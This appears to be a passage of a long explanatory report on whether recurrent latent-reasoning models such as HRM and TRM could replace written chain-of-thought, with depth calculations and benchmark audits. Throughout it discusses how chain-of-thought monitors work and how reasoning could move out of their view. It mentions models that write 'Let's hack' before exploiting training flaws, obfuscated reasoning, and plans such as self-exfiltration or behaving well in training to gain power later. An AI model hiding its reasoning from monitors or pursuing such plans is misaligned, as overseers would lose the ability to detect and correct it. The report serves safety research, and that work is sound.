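# Will hierarchical recurrent reasoners replace chain-of-thought in frontier general-purpose models?

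## How models reason in text and how recurrent models reason in hidden states

A hierarchical recurrent reasoner is a neural network that updates its hidden states, the vectors of numbers it computes internally, many times at two speeds before it gives an output. The frontier language models of 2026 mostly handle hard problems by writing out intermediate steps as text, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer or act. Reasoning that stays in hidden states is called latent reasoning, and some authors call its medium "neuralese". If latent reasoning took over work that models now do in writing, which this report calls displacement, models might become faster or more capable, because a hidden state can hold far more information than a word. But people and monitoring software would lose text that they now read to find out what a model is doing.

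### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, is a useful example because *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) traces its computation one operation at a time. Its vocabulary has 262,144 tokens. The model looks up each token in a table to get a vector of 1,152 numbers, which is the token's first hidden state. Then 26 layers revise that vector in sequence.

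Gemma is a transformer, the network design behind nearly all frontier systems. Each of its layers has two steps. In the attention step, each position in the text gathers information from the positions before it. The network compares vectors, turns the comparisons into weights, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the information at the earlier positions. In the feed-forward step, the network processes each position separately, expanding its vector from 1,152 numbers to 6,912 and then reducing it back to 1,152. After the last layer, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and a sampling procedure picks one. This single run from input to output is called a forward pass. To produce another token, the model adds the chosen one to the text and runs again.

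Within a forward pass, information can move up through the layers or forward through the text. Layer 10 can use what layer 9 computed at the same position and at every earlier one, but nothing that layer 11 computed. A longer text therefore adds parallel computation without lengthening the chain of dependent steps. In Gemma, that chain is 26 layers long for each token, however hard the problem.

### Why long problems need written steps

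A transformer can do longer step-by-step calculations if it writes down intermediate results. One example is squaring a twenty-digit number, adding the next number on a list, keeping the last twenty digits, and repeating this 500 times. Each round needs the result of the one before, so there is no obvious way to do them all at once, and a 26-layer network runs out of layers long before the last round. But if the model writes down the result of round one, it can take that number as input and use all 26 layers for round two. This is central to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from AI companies, universities and safety organisations. It argues that the chain of thought serves as a transformer's working memory, because emitted tokens are the only route by which information from later layers can get back to earlier ones.

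Complexity theory partly supports the argument. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah explain that a transformer with a fixed number of layers corresponds to a circuit of limited depth. If conjectures that most complexity theorists accept are true, low-depth circuits cannot solve certain problems that an ordinary step-by-step program solves in reasonable time. One such problem is planning in Markov decision processes, a standard model of acting under uncertainty. These results describe how the required depth grows with problem size. Only experiments can show at which task a particular 60-layer model will fail.

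A written token also carries far less information than a hidden state. One token from a vocabulary of 262,144 carries at most 18 bits, while a hidden state of 1,152 sixteen-bit numbers can hold 18,432 bits, about a thousand times as much. When a model writes down a step, it discards nearly all of what its top layer computed at that position and rebuilds what it needs from the text and the earlier layers' stored results. Much of the appeal of latent reasoning is that it avoids this discarding and rebuilding.

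### What the text gives an overseer

Long reasoning has to be written out as text, so people can read it. A CoT monitor is an automated system that reads a model's chain of thought and flags signs of harmful behaviour. CoT monitorability is how well an overseer can detect or predict what a model is doing by reading its chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect it to be high. Models need to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, and they may also do so on easier tasks out of habit. For example, models about to exploit a flaw in their training have written lines such as "Let's hack". The first reason is stronger, because a model can lose the habit of writing out its reasoning more easily than the need to do so.

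The argument from necessity supports oversight only if dangerous behaviour requires long reasoning. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, expects that much of it does. To start an unauthorised copy of itself inside a company, or to behave well in training so as to gain power later, a model would have to develop and revise a strategy, and a shallow network would have to do that in writing. Overseers also need the words to mean what they appear to mean. The case for this rests on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict human text and so starts out using tokens roughly as people do. Later reinforcement learning can make its use of tokens less like ours, because it rewards correct final answers regardless of how the model reaches them.

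Researchers disagree about how far to trust the text. Several groups have found chains of thought that left out what drove a model's answer. Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk based on the position paper, argued that critics overstate the problem because they test models on questions that need no written reasoning, where a model can write a chain it does not use. Korbak pointed to work from METR, an independent evaluator, and Google DeepMind in which chains became more faithful as tasks got harder. That is a fair reply about hard tasks, but it leaves open what a model can do on tasks that need no written reasoning. On those tasks the text is inherently an incomplete record, because computation that fits inside one forward pass need not appear in it, and a model can write innocuous steps while the part that matters happens in its hidden states.

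Gould, Ward and colleagues (2026) measured that threshold in *Think Fast*. They gave frontier models more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks and made them answer without any written reasoning, which tests their no-CoT capability. For each model, they then estimated how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached just over three minutes. The figure for frontier models has doubled roughly every year for six years, and their median forecast passes 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030, with wide uncertainty. Some displacement of chain-of-thought is thus already under way without recurrent designs, which matter to the extent that they speed it up.

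### Three kinds of recurrence

A network is recurrent when it feeds the result of a computation back into the same computation. *Dynamic Parameter Reuse Augments Reasoning via Latent Chain of Thought*, a review of recurrent designs, distinguishes recurrence over depth from recurrence over time, meaning along the input sequence. The kind of recurrence strongly affects what an overseer can read.

Recurrence over depth produces a looped transformer, which applies the same block of layers several times before it emits each token. The number of passes is its loop count. A 30-layer block that runs twice performs as many dependent steps as 60 separate layers, with half the weights to store. After the last pass, the model emits an ordinary token and continues the text like any other transformer. Looping lengthens the hidden computation between tokens, but that computation still has a limit.

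That limit depends on how the model caches earlier computation. A transformer stores what each layer's attention step needs from earlier positions so that it doesn't have to recompute it. Some looped designs save memory by letting different passes share one cache. An early pass on the current token can then read what a late pass computed on the previous token, so results flow from the top of the network to the bottom without going through text. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) points out that the hidden chain in such a model lengthens with every token, so a low loop count alone doesn't guarantee that the chain stays short.

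Recurrence over the sequence carries reasoning from one step to the next without written tokens. COCONUT, a method from Meta, feeds the model's final hidden state into the first layer as the next input, in place of a word embedding. Each of these latent steps takes about as much computation as writing a token and passes on the whole vector. A model can take a thousand latent steps without producing any text. Older recurrent neural networks also carry a state along the text, but each layer passes its state to the same layer at the next position. Their longest chain of sequential computation therefore grows with the number of layers plus the number of tokens, rather than with the product of the two, as in COCONUT.

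Hierarchical recurrence uses two modules that update at different rates. The fast module updates its hidden state several times while the slow module's state stays fixed. The slow module then uses the result to update once, which gives the fast module a new context, and the cycle repeats. With *N* slow updates and *T* fast updates per slow update, the network performs *N* × (*T* + 1) module updates before it gives an output. This makes it recurrence over depth on the axes above, with two update rates instead of one. The design doesn't rule out combining it with token-by-token writing.

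### Recurrence does not by itself remove the text

A looped transformer can run its block four times for every token and still write ten thousand tokens of reasoning. The architecture limits how much reasoning a model could do in hidden states, and training and cost determine how much of that hidden reasoning replaces written reasoning. Three outcomes are possible, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one as evidence for another.

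Recurrence may supplement written reasoning without replacing it. Each token gets more computation and improves as a result, while the chain of thought carries the same steps as before. In partial displacement, some of those steps, such as arithmetic or choosing between two plans, move into hidden states. The chain of thought gets shorter or develops gaps, but long tasks still depend on it. In full displacement, a model works through open-ended problems in hidden states and writes only its answers and its instructions to other software.

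A higher benchmark score is compatible with all three. Researchers can learn more by changing how much the model writes. In a comment on Arike's *On Recent Results in LLM Latent Reasoning* (2025), a review of early work in the field, nostalgebraist asked whether latent reasoning and ordinary chains of thought behave "more like substitutes or complements" when a model has both. Adding loops would leave the gain from writing unchanged if they are complements, but shrink it if they are substitutes. In the second case, developers who pay for every token would have a reason to cut the text.

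Recurrence can still cause problems for an overseer when a model also reasons in text. The model can write readable tokens while a second stream of hidden state runs from step to step. Researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere have proposed such designs, and in all of them a fluent chain of thought is weak evidence about where the reasoning took place.

The full-bandwidth transformer, which Wang and colleagues described in 2026, is one example: it passes a hidden state forward alongside its words.

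### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, who work at Google DeepMind, proposed a way to put a number on how much a design could do silently. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent computation steps that a system can perform without passing through something readable. Counting layers would be simpler, but designers disagree about what makes a layer, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues borrow a measure from complexity theory. They picture the network as a circuit of simple gates with at most two inputs each. Adding up eight numbers then takes three levels, because the gates can add pairs at the same time, and adding up *n* numbers takes log₂ *n* levels, rounded up. The depth of a network with weights θ is the longest path through the shallowest circuit that computes the same function:

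$$\text{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \in C}\ \text{length}(P)$$

Here *C* ranges over circuits of reasonable size, which excludes giant lookup tables, and *P* ranges over the paths in each circuit. Nobody can find the shallowest circuit for a real model, so researchers construct one good circuit and report its depth as an upper bound. To calculate opaque depth, they mark some points in the circuit as readable and measure depth only between those points. In an ordinary transformer, every emitted token is readable, so a ten-thousand-token chain of thought has the same opaque depth as a single forward pass.

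Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest judging whether a bottleneck is readable by whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the information at that point, and whether training pushed that information towards human language. Redwood Research published its own version in September 2026, which Sheffield and colleagues turned into a paper in November. It replaces these judgements with rules that a developer can apply before training starts. A readable bottleneck must begin as the output of a model that learned to imitate human-made material, including code and images as well as prose. It may use only tokens whose meanings come from that training, apart from a few with an obvious function, such as an end-of-text marker. The developer must not alter the model so that it treats the tokens as some other kind of data. Training also must not send gradients, the signals that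 adjust a network's weights, back through the tokens from later steps, because that would reshape the tokens to suit the next layer whether or not people could still follow them.

The two versions differ on whether a weighted blend of several likely tokens, which some methods feed the model in place of a single token, counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count it as readable because it consists of known tokens and training has not changed. Sheffield and colleagues would not, because the model never saw such blends in pretraining. This choice can greatly change the measured depth. DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model, drafts a whole block of text and revises it over as many as 48 passes, carrying forward both the draft and a set of vectors each time. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated an opaque depth 28.6 times that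 of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if the vectors count as unreadable, and 1.1 times if they count as readable. They argued for the lower figure because restricting each vector to its eight most likely tokens did not lower the model's benchmark scores. Sheffield and colleagues still class the model as deep, and doubt that this sort of decoding will keep working in larger models.

For a standard transformer with *L* layers, hidden size *d* and a text of *S* tokens, Redwood's approximation is:

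$$\text{depth} \approx L \cdot \left(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\right)$$

The brackets mean rounding up. Most of each layer's depth comes from sums. Three sums run over roughly *d* numbers, and a fourth, in the feed-forward step, runs over 4*d*, so it takes two more levels than log₂ *d*. Attention adds a sum over the text and another over about 128 numbers, which takes seven levels. Smaller operations take eight levels, and the 17 in the formula is 2 + 7 + 8. For Gemma 3 1B, the formula gives 1,976, close to the 1,954 that Redwood Research obtained by going through the model in detail.

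Consider a larger model with 60 layers, a hidden size of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens. The logarithms are 13 and 17, so each layer contributes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86, and the whole stack comes to 5,160. Recurrence multiplies that figure:

| Design | Calculation | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| 60 separate layers | 60 × 86 | 5,160 |
| 30-layer block, looped twice | 2 × 30 × 86 | 5,160 |
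| 60-layer stack, looped four times | 4 × 60 × 86 | 20,640 |
| 60-layer stack, 1,000 latent steps | 1,000 × 60 × 86 | 5,160,000 |

Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with a written chain of thought whose depth exceeded 17,000, and would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that. Looping the full stack four times gives a depth slightly above the open-model maximum, while a thousand latent steps give about 300 times that maximum. Looping a smaller block need not add any depth. Knowing that a model is recurrent therefore tells us little about its depth without the loop count and block size, which is why OpenAI's chief scientist answered worries about GPT-6 Astra by comparing its depth with GPT-4's.

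Ordinary growth barely changes the number. In the example, doubling the length of the text adds 60 and doubling the hidden size adds 240. Redwood Research estimates that depth in open models has grown with roughly the fourth root of the parameters active in a forward pass. Since training compute has historically grown fivefold a year, this implies that depth grows by a factor of about 1.22 a year, doubling every three to four years. Looping a full stack four times would increase depth as much as about seven years of that trend.

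Figures from different counting methods are not directly comparable. For Gemma 3 1B, Brown-Cohen and colleagues got 4,490 by hand and 5,728 with their automatic calculator, while Redwood got 1,954. The counts use different gates and reflect different amounts of effort to find shortcuts. Ratios between models counted with the same method are more reliable than absolute values.

A design can also score high for trivial reasons. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, repeats a small normalising calculation in every layer. This adds 12,200 to its depth under Redwood Research's rules, although the calculation involves only 16 numbers at a time and nothing the model has learned. Redwood regards this as a flaw in the definition. It is more concerned about Kimi-K3, another open model, whose attention carries a running state along the text. Engineers can rearrange that calculation to run largely in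 parallel, so it adds only moderately to depth, but the added steps involve what the model has learned.

The more serious omission is in the opposite direction, because the depth figure stays the same even if training turns a chain of thought into a private jumble of words, as long as the tokens still derive from human language. Sheffield and colleagues chose this deliberately, so that a developer could calculate the figure in advance. Training can make a chain of thought harder to monitor even without punishing the model for what it writes there. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways that training on final outputs alone can do this. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may carry the habit over into its reasoning, and safe-looking reasoning may earn rewards because it makes safe-looking answers more likely. Even without recurrence, a standard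 transformer with a depth of 5,160 could become very hard to monitor in this way.

Depth also measures only capacity. A looped model may waste its extra passes, and two models of equal depth may differ widely in what they can do without writing. No-CoT tests such as those of Gould and colleagues measure that ability more directly, but they need a finished model, and a poor result may mean only that the model did not use its full ability without its usual text. Depth doesn't account for parallel computation either. Many agents that exchange hidden states could together do far more unreadable computation than one agent while barely lengthening the longest chain of serial steps, so Redwood Research suggests tracking the total computation of any group of models that communicate without readable text.

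## The Hierarchical Reasoning Model on Sudoku, mazes and ARC puzzles

In June 2025 Sapient Intelligence, an AI company in Singapore, released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which made hierarchical recurrence widely known. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* that HRM had learned to solve very hard Sudokus, large mazes and abstract grid puzzles from about 1,000 examples of each. HRM has 27 million parameters, uses no pretraining, and writes no intermediate steps. Wang and colleagues called chain of thought "a crutch" and presented HRM as a step towards general-purpose reasoning systems.

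Other researchers have since reproduced most of the scores, but they have found much less evidence that the two-speed design produced them. If other parts of the training method were mostly responsible, the scores give developers of language models little reason to adopt the hierarchy.

### From an unsolved grid to an answer

HRM takes in a whole puzzle and returns a whole solution. It reads a 9×9 Sudoku as 81 tokens, one per cell, with a token of its own for a blank. An input network $f_I$ turns these tokens, $x$, into vectors of 512 numbers:

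$$\tilde{x} = f_I(x)$$

The model also keeps two hidden states, each with a 512-number vector for every cell. At every step $i$, the fast module $f_L$ updates the fast state $z_L$, using its previous value, the slow state $z_H$ and the puzzle:

$$z_L^i = f_L(z_L^{i-1}, z_H^{i-1}, \tilde{x})$$

The slow module $f_H$ updates $z_H$ once every $T$ steps:

$$z_H^i = \begin{cases} f_H(z_H^{i-1}, z_L^i) & \text{if } i \text{ is a multiple of } T \\ z_H^{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

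After $N$ such cycles, an output network reads the answer from the slow state:

$$\hat{y} = f_O(z_H^{NT})$$

Both modules are four-layer transformers. Unlike a language model, they use attention in both directions, so every cell can gather information from every other cell.

Wang and colleagues used two cycles of two fast steps. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025), which introduced HRM's single-network successor, lists the six resulting updates. The last column concerns training.

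| Update | Module | What it takes in | Learning signal passes through it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fast | Both states and the puzzle | No |
| 2 | Fast | Both states and the puzzle | No |
| 3 | Slow | Both states | No |
| 4 | Fast | Both states and the puzzle | No |
| 5 | Fast | Both states and the puzzle | Yes |
| 6 | Slow | Both states | Yes |

Suppose the top-left cell of a Sudoku is blank, and its row, column and box already contain every digit except 3 and 8. In update 1, the cell's vector can pick up the digits already placed through attention, which is enough to narrow the options to 3 and 8. Choosing between them depends on other blank cells. Update 1 has revised their vectors too, so update 2 can use their narrowed options. The slow module then merges the result into $z_H$, and the fast module begins its next cycle with the updated $z_H$ as context. Nobody programmed these deductions,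 and the network may do something quite different, but it has this information available at each point.

After update 6, the output network gives every cell a probability for each digit, and the model takes the most likely one. It fills all the cells at once, so the first grid may well have an 8 in the top-left corner and another 8 further along the row. HRM then runs the same six updates again, starting from the hidden states at the end of the first run, and can change one of the 8s to a 3. Wang and colleagues call each run a segment and allow up to 16.

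Each segment runs six updates of four layers, or 24 layers, so 16 segments run 384. Redwood Research's approximation for opaque serial depth gives 60 per layer at this size (4 × 9 + 7 + 17), or about 23,000 for the full run. That exceeds Sheffield and colleagues' maximum of 17,000 for open language models, even though this network is thousands of times smaller than the largest of those models.

Wang and colleagues decoded the model's intermediate states into grids. On Sudoku, the model filled in cells, broke the rules in some places and later undid some of its entries, which they compared to a search that backtracks from dead ends. On mazes, several candidate paths appeared together, and most later disappeared. Wang and colleagues did not claim to know what algorithm the network runs, and later studies of its hidden states have questioned the comparison with search.

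HRM has two speeds because the hidden state of an ordinary recurrent network tends to stop changing after only a few updates, and further updates then achieve nothing. In HRM, each slow update changes the fast module's context, so the fast state starts changing again. Wang and colleagues measured how much each update altered the states. As they had hoped, the fast state's changes shrank within each cycle and jumped after each slow update, while the changes in a standard recurrent network quickly fell towards zero.

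### Training without retracing every step

A network learns by working backwards from its error to find how much each weight contributed. The usual method for recurrent networks retraces every update, so it has to store every intermediate state, and its memory use grows with the number of steps. HRM avoids this with an approximation from the theory of deep equilibrium models, which repeat an update until their state stops changing.

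Write one round of updates as $F(z, \theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights, and suppose that repeated rounds settle at a fixed point $z^* = F(z^*, \theta)$. Differentiating both sides gives the exact gradient:

$$\frac{\partial z^*}{\partial \theta} = (I - J)^{-1}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta} = (I + J + J^2 + \dots)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta}$$

The matrix $J$ measures how strongly the state after a round depends on the state before it, and each further power of $J$ traces the influence of the weights back through one more round. HRM keeps only the first term, $I$, so the learning signal passes only from the output network through the last slow update and the last fast update to the input vectors. Memory use therefore stays constant regardless of the number of earlier updates.

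A one-dimensional case shows how large the approximation's error can be. If $F(z) = az + \theta$, the fixed point is $\theta/(1-a)$ and its exact gradient with respect to $\theta$ is $1/(1-a)$, while the approximation always gives 1. The exact gradient is 1.11 when $a = 0.1$ but 10 when $a = 0.9$. The approximation works best when each round depends only weakly on the one before, but the model is meant to carry out long chains of dependent steps.

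It is also doubtful that HRM reaches a fixed point. Jolicoeur-Martineau notes that only four updates run before the model applies the approximation. The states were still changing even in the longer run that Wang and colleagues chose as an illustration, which had seven cycles of seven steps. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that trained HRMs violate the fixed-point assumption. The procedure still trains a working model, so its success needs some other explanation.

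*Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Ge, Liao and Poggio, 2025) suggests that HRM's training resembles that of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in stages. It compares HRM in particular to consistency models, which learn to jump from a noisy image straight to the clean one. HRM similarly learns to go from a half-finished hidden state straight to the finished answer. On this view, a fixed point is unnecessary as long as the network is trained to improve states like those it will encounter.

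It gets that practice from a method Wang and colleagues call deep supervision. After every segment, the training program compares the predicted grid with the correct solution and adjusts the weights. It then passes the hidden states to the next segment but cuts the gradient between segments, so each adjustment treats the segment's starting state as fixed. A puzzle that runs for 16 segments produces 16 adjustments, all towards the same solution.

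Spending 16 segments on every puzzle would be wasteful, so HRM also learns when to stop. A small output attached to the slow state estimates the value of halting, $Q_{\text{halt}}$, and of continuing, $Q_{\text{continue}}$. Training pushes these estimates after segment $m$ towards the targets

$$G_{\text{halt}}^m = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{y}^m = y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad G_{\text{continue}}^m = \max\left(Q_{\text{halt}}^{m+1},\, Q_{\text{continue}}^{m+1}\right)$$

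The model is trained to estimate the value of halting and the value of continuing. The target for halting is 1 if the whole grid is right, and the target for continuing is the value the model predicts for the next segment. At the segment limit, the target for continuing uses only the predicted value of halting. Training moves on to a new puzzle once the estimate for halting exceeds the estimate for continuing, but it sometimes imposes a random minimum number of segments so that the model also trains on long runs. Sudoku puzzles took fewer than two segments on average.

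At test time, HRM runs all 16 segments regardless of the halting signal. Ge and colleagues let it stop early and found no gain in accuracy, although the model solved some hard Sudokus in two to four segments.

### Scores and what they compare

Wang and colleagues assembled a new Sudoku benchmark, Sudoku-Extreme, because existing ones were too easy. They measured difficulty by counting how often tdoku, a conventional solver, had to guess and backtrack. Sudoku-Extreme averages 22 backtracks per puzzle, compared with 0.45 for a recent set of handmade puzzles. They trained HRM on 1,000 of its puzzles, plus many copies of each with the digits permuted and the grid rearranged in ways that keep the puzzle valid. The test set has about 423,000 other puzzles. Maze-Hard has 1,000 training mazes and 1,000 test mazes on a 30×30 grid, and the model must mark the shortest route, which is always longer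 than 110 steps.

The third kind of puzzle comes from ARC-AGI, a benchmark of coloured grids. Each task has two or three examples of a hidden rule turning one grid into another, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version of ARC-AGI-1. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles that each system solved completely, with two attempts allowed on ARC. The figures come from Wang and colleagues and from Jolicoeur-Martineau.

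| System | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| Transformer of the same size, direct answer | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 | 1.3 |
| Claude 3.7 (larger reasoning budget on ARC) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 28.6 | 0.7 |
| o3-mini-high | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.5 | 3.0 |

Sapient trained a separate HRM for each column in the first row, and the one that solves Sudokus cannot solve mazes. The Sudoku model was trained on about a million variants of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles with their solutions. The language models in the last three rows were general-purpose systems from early 2025 that had no training on these benchmarks. Wang and colleagues tested them on the Sudokus and mazes through their developers' APIs and took their ARC scores from the public leaderboard.

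The comparison shows that those language models' written reasoning failed on puzzles that need long searches, but not that hidden reasoning beats written reasoning when both have the same preparation. The Sudokus can also be solved without any learning, as tdoku does. On ARC, some language models were already well ahead. By October 2025, Jolicoeur-Martineau listed Grok 4 at 66.7% on ARC-AGI-1 and 16.0% on ARC-AGI-2.

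The abstract of the HRM paper mentions 1,000 training samples and "nearly perfect performance" on Sudoku in consecutive sentences, but the near-perfect result comes from a different experiment that used the full training set of 3.8 million puzzles. When trained on 1,000 puzzles, HRM solved 55%.

The same-size transformer in the second row is a better baseline because it trained on the same puzzles. But HRM differs from it both in having fast and slow modules and in refining its answer over repeated segments, so the table cannot show which difference produced the gain.

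### ARC Prize's audit

ARC Prize, the foundation that maintains the ARC-AGI benchmarks, separated the two in August 2025. Its analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, first tested HRM on tasks that are not available online. HRM solved 32% of 100 such tasks from ARC-AGI-1, at $1.48 per task. This was about nine points below its score on the public tasks. Some variation is normal because the two sets are not calibrated to be equally hard, but this drop was at the high end of the normal range. If the model had merely overfitted the public tasks, ARC Prize would have expected 10% or less. On ARC-AGI-2, where the sets are calibrated, HRM solved 2% of 120 tasks, which ARC Prize did not consider meaningful progress.

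The auditors then replaced the fast and slow modules with an ordinary transformer of about the same size and kept the rest of the method, including the repeated segments. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about five points of HRM on ARC-AGI-1. Jolicoeur-Martineau reports 35.7% for the transformer and 39.0% for HRM. The two models scored the same with a single segment. A gap opened with more segments, then narrowed as the number rose further. HRM also uses more computation than the transformer, which may account for some of the remaining difference. Using more or fewer than two fast steps or two slow steps lowered the score.

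The repeated segments mattered far more. Going from one segment to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. Jolicoeur-Martineau reports an overall rise from 19% to 39%. Learned halting changed the score by only a few points compared with always running 16 segments.

Most of the benefit of repeated segments on ARC comes from their effect on the weights during training, and little comes from longer hidden computation on the puzzle at hand. The auditors tested this by training a model with up to 16 segments and then letting it use only one at test time. It still beat a model trained with a single segment by more than 15 points. Wang and colleagues had already noticed that extra segments at test time clearly helped on Sudoku but hardly at all on ARC, where they thought solutions usually need only a few transformations.

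The audit's other main finding is that HRM cannot attempt a new ARC task until someone has trained it on that task's demonstrations. A language model receives the demonstrations and the test grid together, but HRM receives only the test grid and an identifier, a learned vector that represents one task under one particular rotation, reflection or recolouring. HRM learns what the identifier means from the demonstrations during training. The training set therefore includes the demonstrations of the tasks later used to test the model. This is not a leak, because the test answers stay hidden. ARC Prize had to train HRM on the hidden tasks' demonstrations as well, so the 32% is a score for the training method rather than for a finished model.

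Training on tasks other than the evaluation tasks contributed fairly little. Of the 960 tasks in the original training set, 400 were the evaluation tasks and the rest came from the ARC-AGI-1 training set and a related benchmark. When the auditors trained on the 400 evaluation tasks alone, the score fell from 41% to 31%. They concluded that most of HRM's performance comes from fitting the specific tasks it will be tested on, using each task's demonstrations as a tiny training set. They expected a model trained on one task at a time to score about 21%, as an earlier method of that kind had, but they did not run the experiment. In its analysis of the 2025 competition, ARC Prize described such networks as storing a task-solving program directly in their weights.

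The identifiers also complicate the claim that HRM is small. Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, count 27.3 million parameters in the network and another 448.7 million in the table of identifiers, which at 512 parameters each is about 876,000 identifiers. HRM uses only one identifier for each grid, so the table adds almost nothing to the computation, but the ARC model as a whole has about 17 times as many parameters as is usually reported.

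Most of these identifiers exist because the method turns each task into about 1,000 variants. At test time, HRM answers every variant, undoes the transformation, and submits the two most common answers. The audit found that 300 variants per task worked nearly as well as 1,000, and that 30 came within four points of the best score. The variants helped mainly during training, since using fewer of them at test time lowered the score much less than training on fewer.

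Sapient's researchers told ARC Prize that earlier versions of HRM read the demonstrations directly, as a language model does. They said this worked well on larger collections of ARC-like tasks, but that identifiers did much better on the small official set. ARC Prize did not check this. If it is right, HRM depends on identifiers because data is scarce, not because recurrent reasoning requires them.

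### Hierarchy and recurrence on Sudoku and mazes

ARC Prize ran its comparisons only on ARC, where extra hidden computation at test time adds little. Sudoku is a fairer test of the hierarchy because extra segments do help there. Ge and colleagues removed the slow module and doubled the fast one to eight layers, keeping the total size the same. The simplified model matched or slightly exceeded HRM on Sudoku and trained in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found that recurrence was necessary on Sudoku-Extreme but that the hierarchy did not clearly improve accuracy.

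Those results leave open whether recurrence itself improves performance outside Sudoku. In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) retrained HRM alongside a non-recurrent control on several kinds of problem. Besides the familiar benchmarks, they used the Game of Life, in which a simple rule changes a grid step by step, and an arithmetic puzzle in which the model fills in the missing operators so that an expression equals a given target.

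| Problem | Non-recurrent control (%) | HRM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 18.3 | 50.0 |
| Maze-Hard | 8.0 | 71.1 |
| ARC-AGI-1, two attempts | 33.5 | 40.3 |
| Game of Life | 8.2 | 5.0 |
| Arithmetic, targets of 0 to 101, as in training | 78.5 | 92.0 |
| Arithmetic, targets of 102 to 201 | 7.5 | 13.8 |

Recurrence helps enormously on mazes and substantially on Sudoku, where a solution depends on many linked deductions. The gain on ARC is modest, in line with the audit. HRM does badly on the Game of Life, which is harder to explain because the problem consists entirely of repeated steps. Other recurrent models in the study scored above 50% on it, so the cause seems to be HRM's particular training or design.

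Shakhvalieva and colleagues also compared separate fast and slow modules with a single shared module at the same total size. Separate modules were slightly better on Sudoku and the Game of Life, and the shared module was better on mazes and ARC. This is further evidence that HRM does not need two networks.

The two modules behave differently once trained. Wang and colleagues estimated how many independent directions each module's hidden state varied in as the model solved Sudokus, and got about 90 for the slow module and 30 for the fast one. In an untrained network, the figures were 41 and 42. They compared this with a similar pattern in the mouse cortex, but acknowledged that such evidence is only correlational. The ablations suggest that recurrent networks can solve Sudokus about as well without this division of labour.

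A weaker version of the two-speed idea has more support. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) built a model with a single network and a single hidden state, in which some numbers change quickly and others slowly. After training on the same 1,000 puzzles, it solved 91% of Sudoku-Extreme, compared with 82% when every number changed at the same rate. Glass and colleagues think the slow numbers help because the model reads its answer only from them, which discourages it from memorising the training puzzles. That explanation doesn't require a planner directing a worker. The benefit might not carry over to a frontier language model, which trains on far more data.

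### What remains of the original claim

The claim about learning from few examples has held up best. *HRM Sudoku-Extreme Checkpoints*, an independent release of retrained models, reports 53% on Sudoku-Extreme, and Shakhvalieva and colleagues got 50%, both close to the published 55%. A small network can learn to solve very hard Sudokus from 1,000 examples without writing out its reasoning, in large part because it repeats its hidden computation. For problems of this type, hidden states can replace a written chain of thought.

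There is much less evidence for the claim about general-purpose reasoning. HRM's accuracy on arithmetic fell from 92% to 14% when the targets were larger than those it had trained on, which suggests it had not learned a general method. It also gives one fixed answer to each input, as Jolicoeur-Martineau notes, whereas many questions have several good answers. The training described here corrects the model after every segment using a complete, known solution. Every Sudoku and maze example comes with one, but a request to plan a project or fix a large program usually does not.

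None of this rules out recurrence in language models, which can be trained with the next word of a text as the known answer. Sapient later trained HRM-Text this way. Shakhvalieva and colleagues propose a more modest use for small recurrent solvers, as tools that a language model can call for narrow algorithmic problems. The language model would still reason in writing and hand over only the search, as it might already do by running a program like tdoku.

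## The Tiny Recursive Model: one network in place of two

In October 2025 Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal, published the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a simpler successor to HRM. TRM uses one two-layer network instead of HRM's two four-layer networks, and beat HRM on all four puzzle benchmarks with about a quarter of the parameters. It won first place in the ARC Prize competition's paper awards, according to the competition's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). TRM's results show that a very small network can make good use of a long hidden computation, and how much that success depends on the form of the puzzles and on what the training method supplies.

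### How TRM revises an answer

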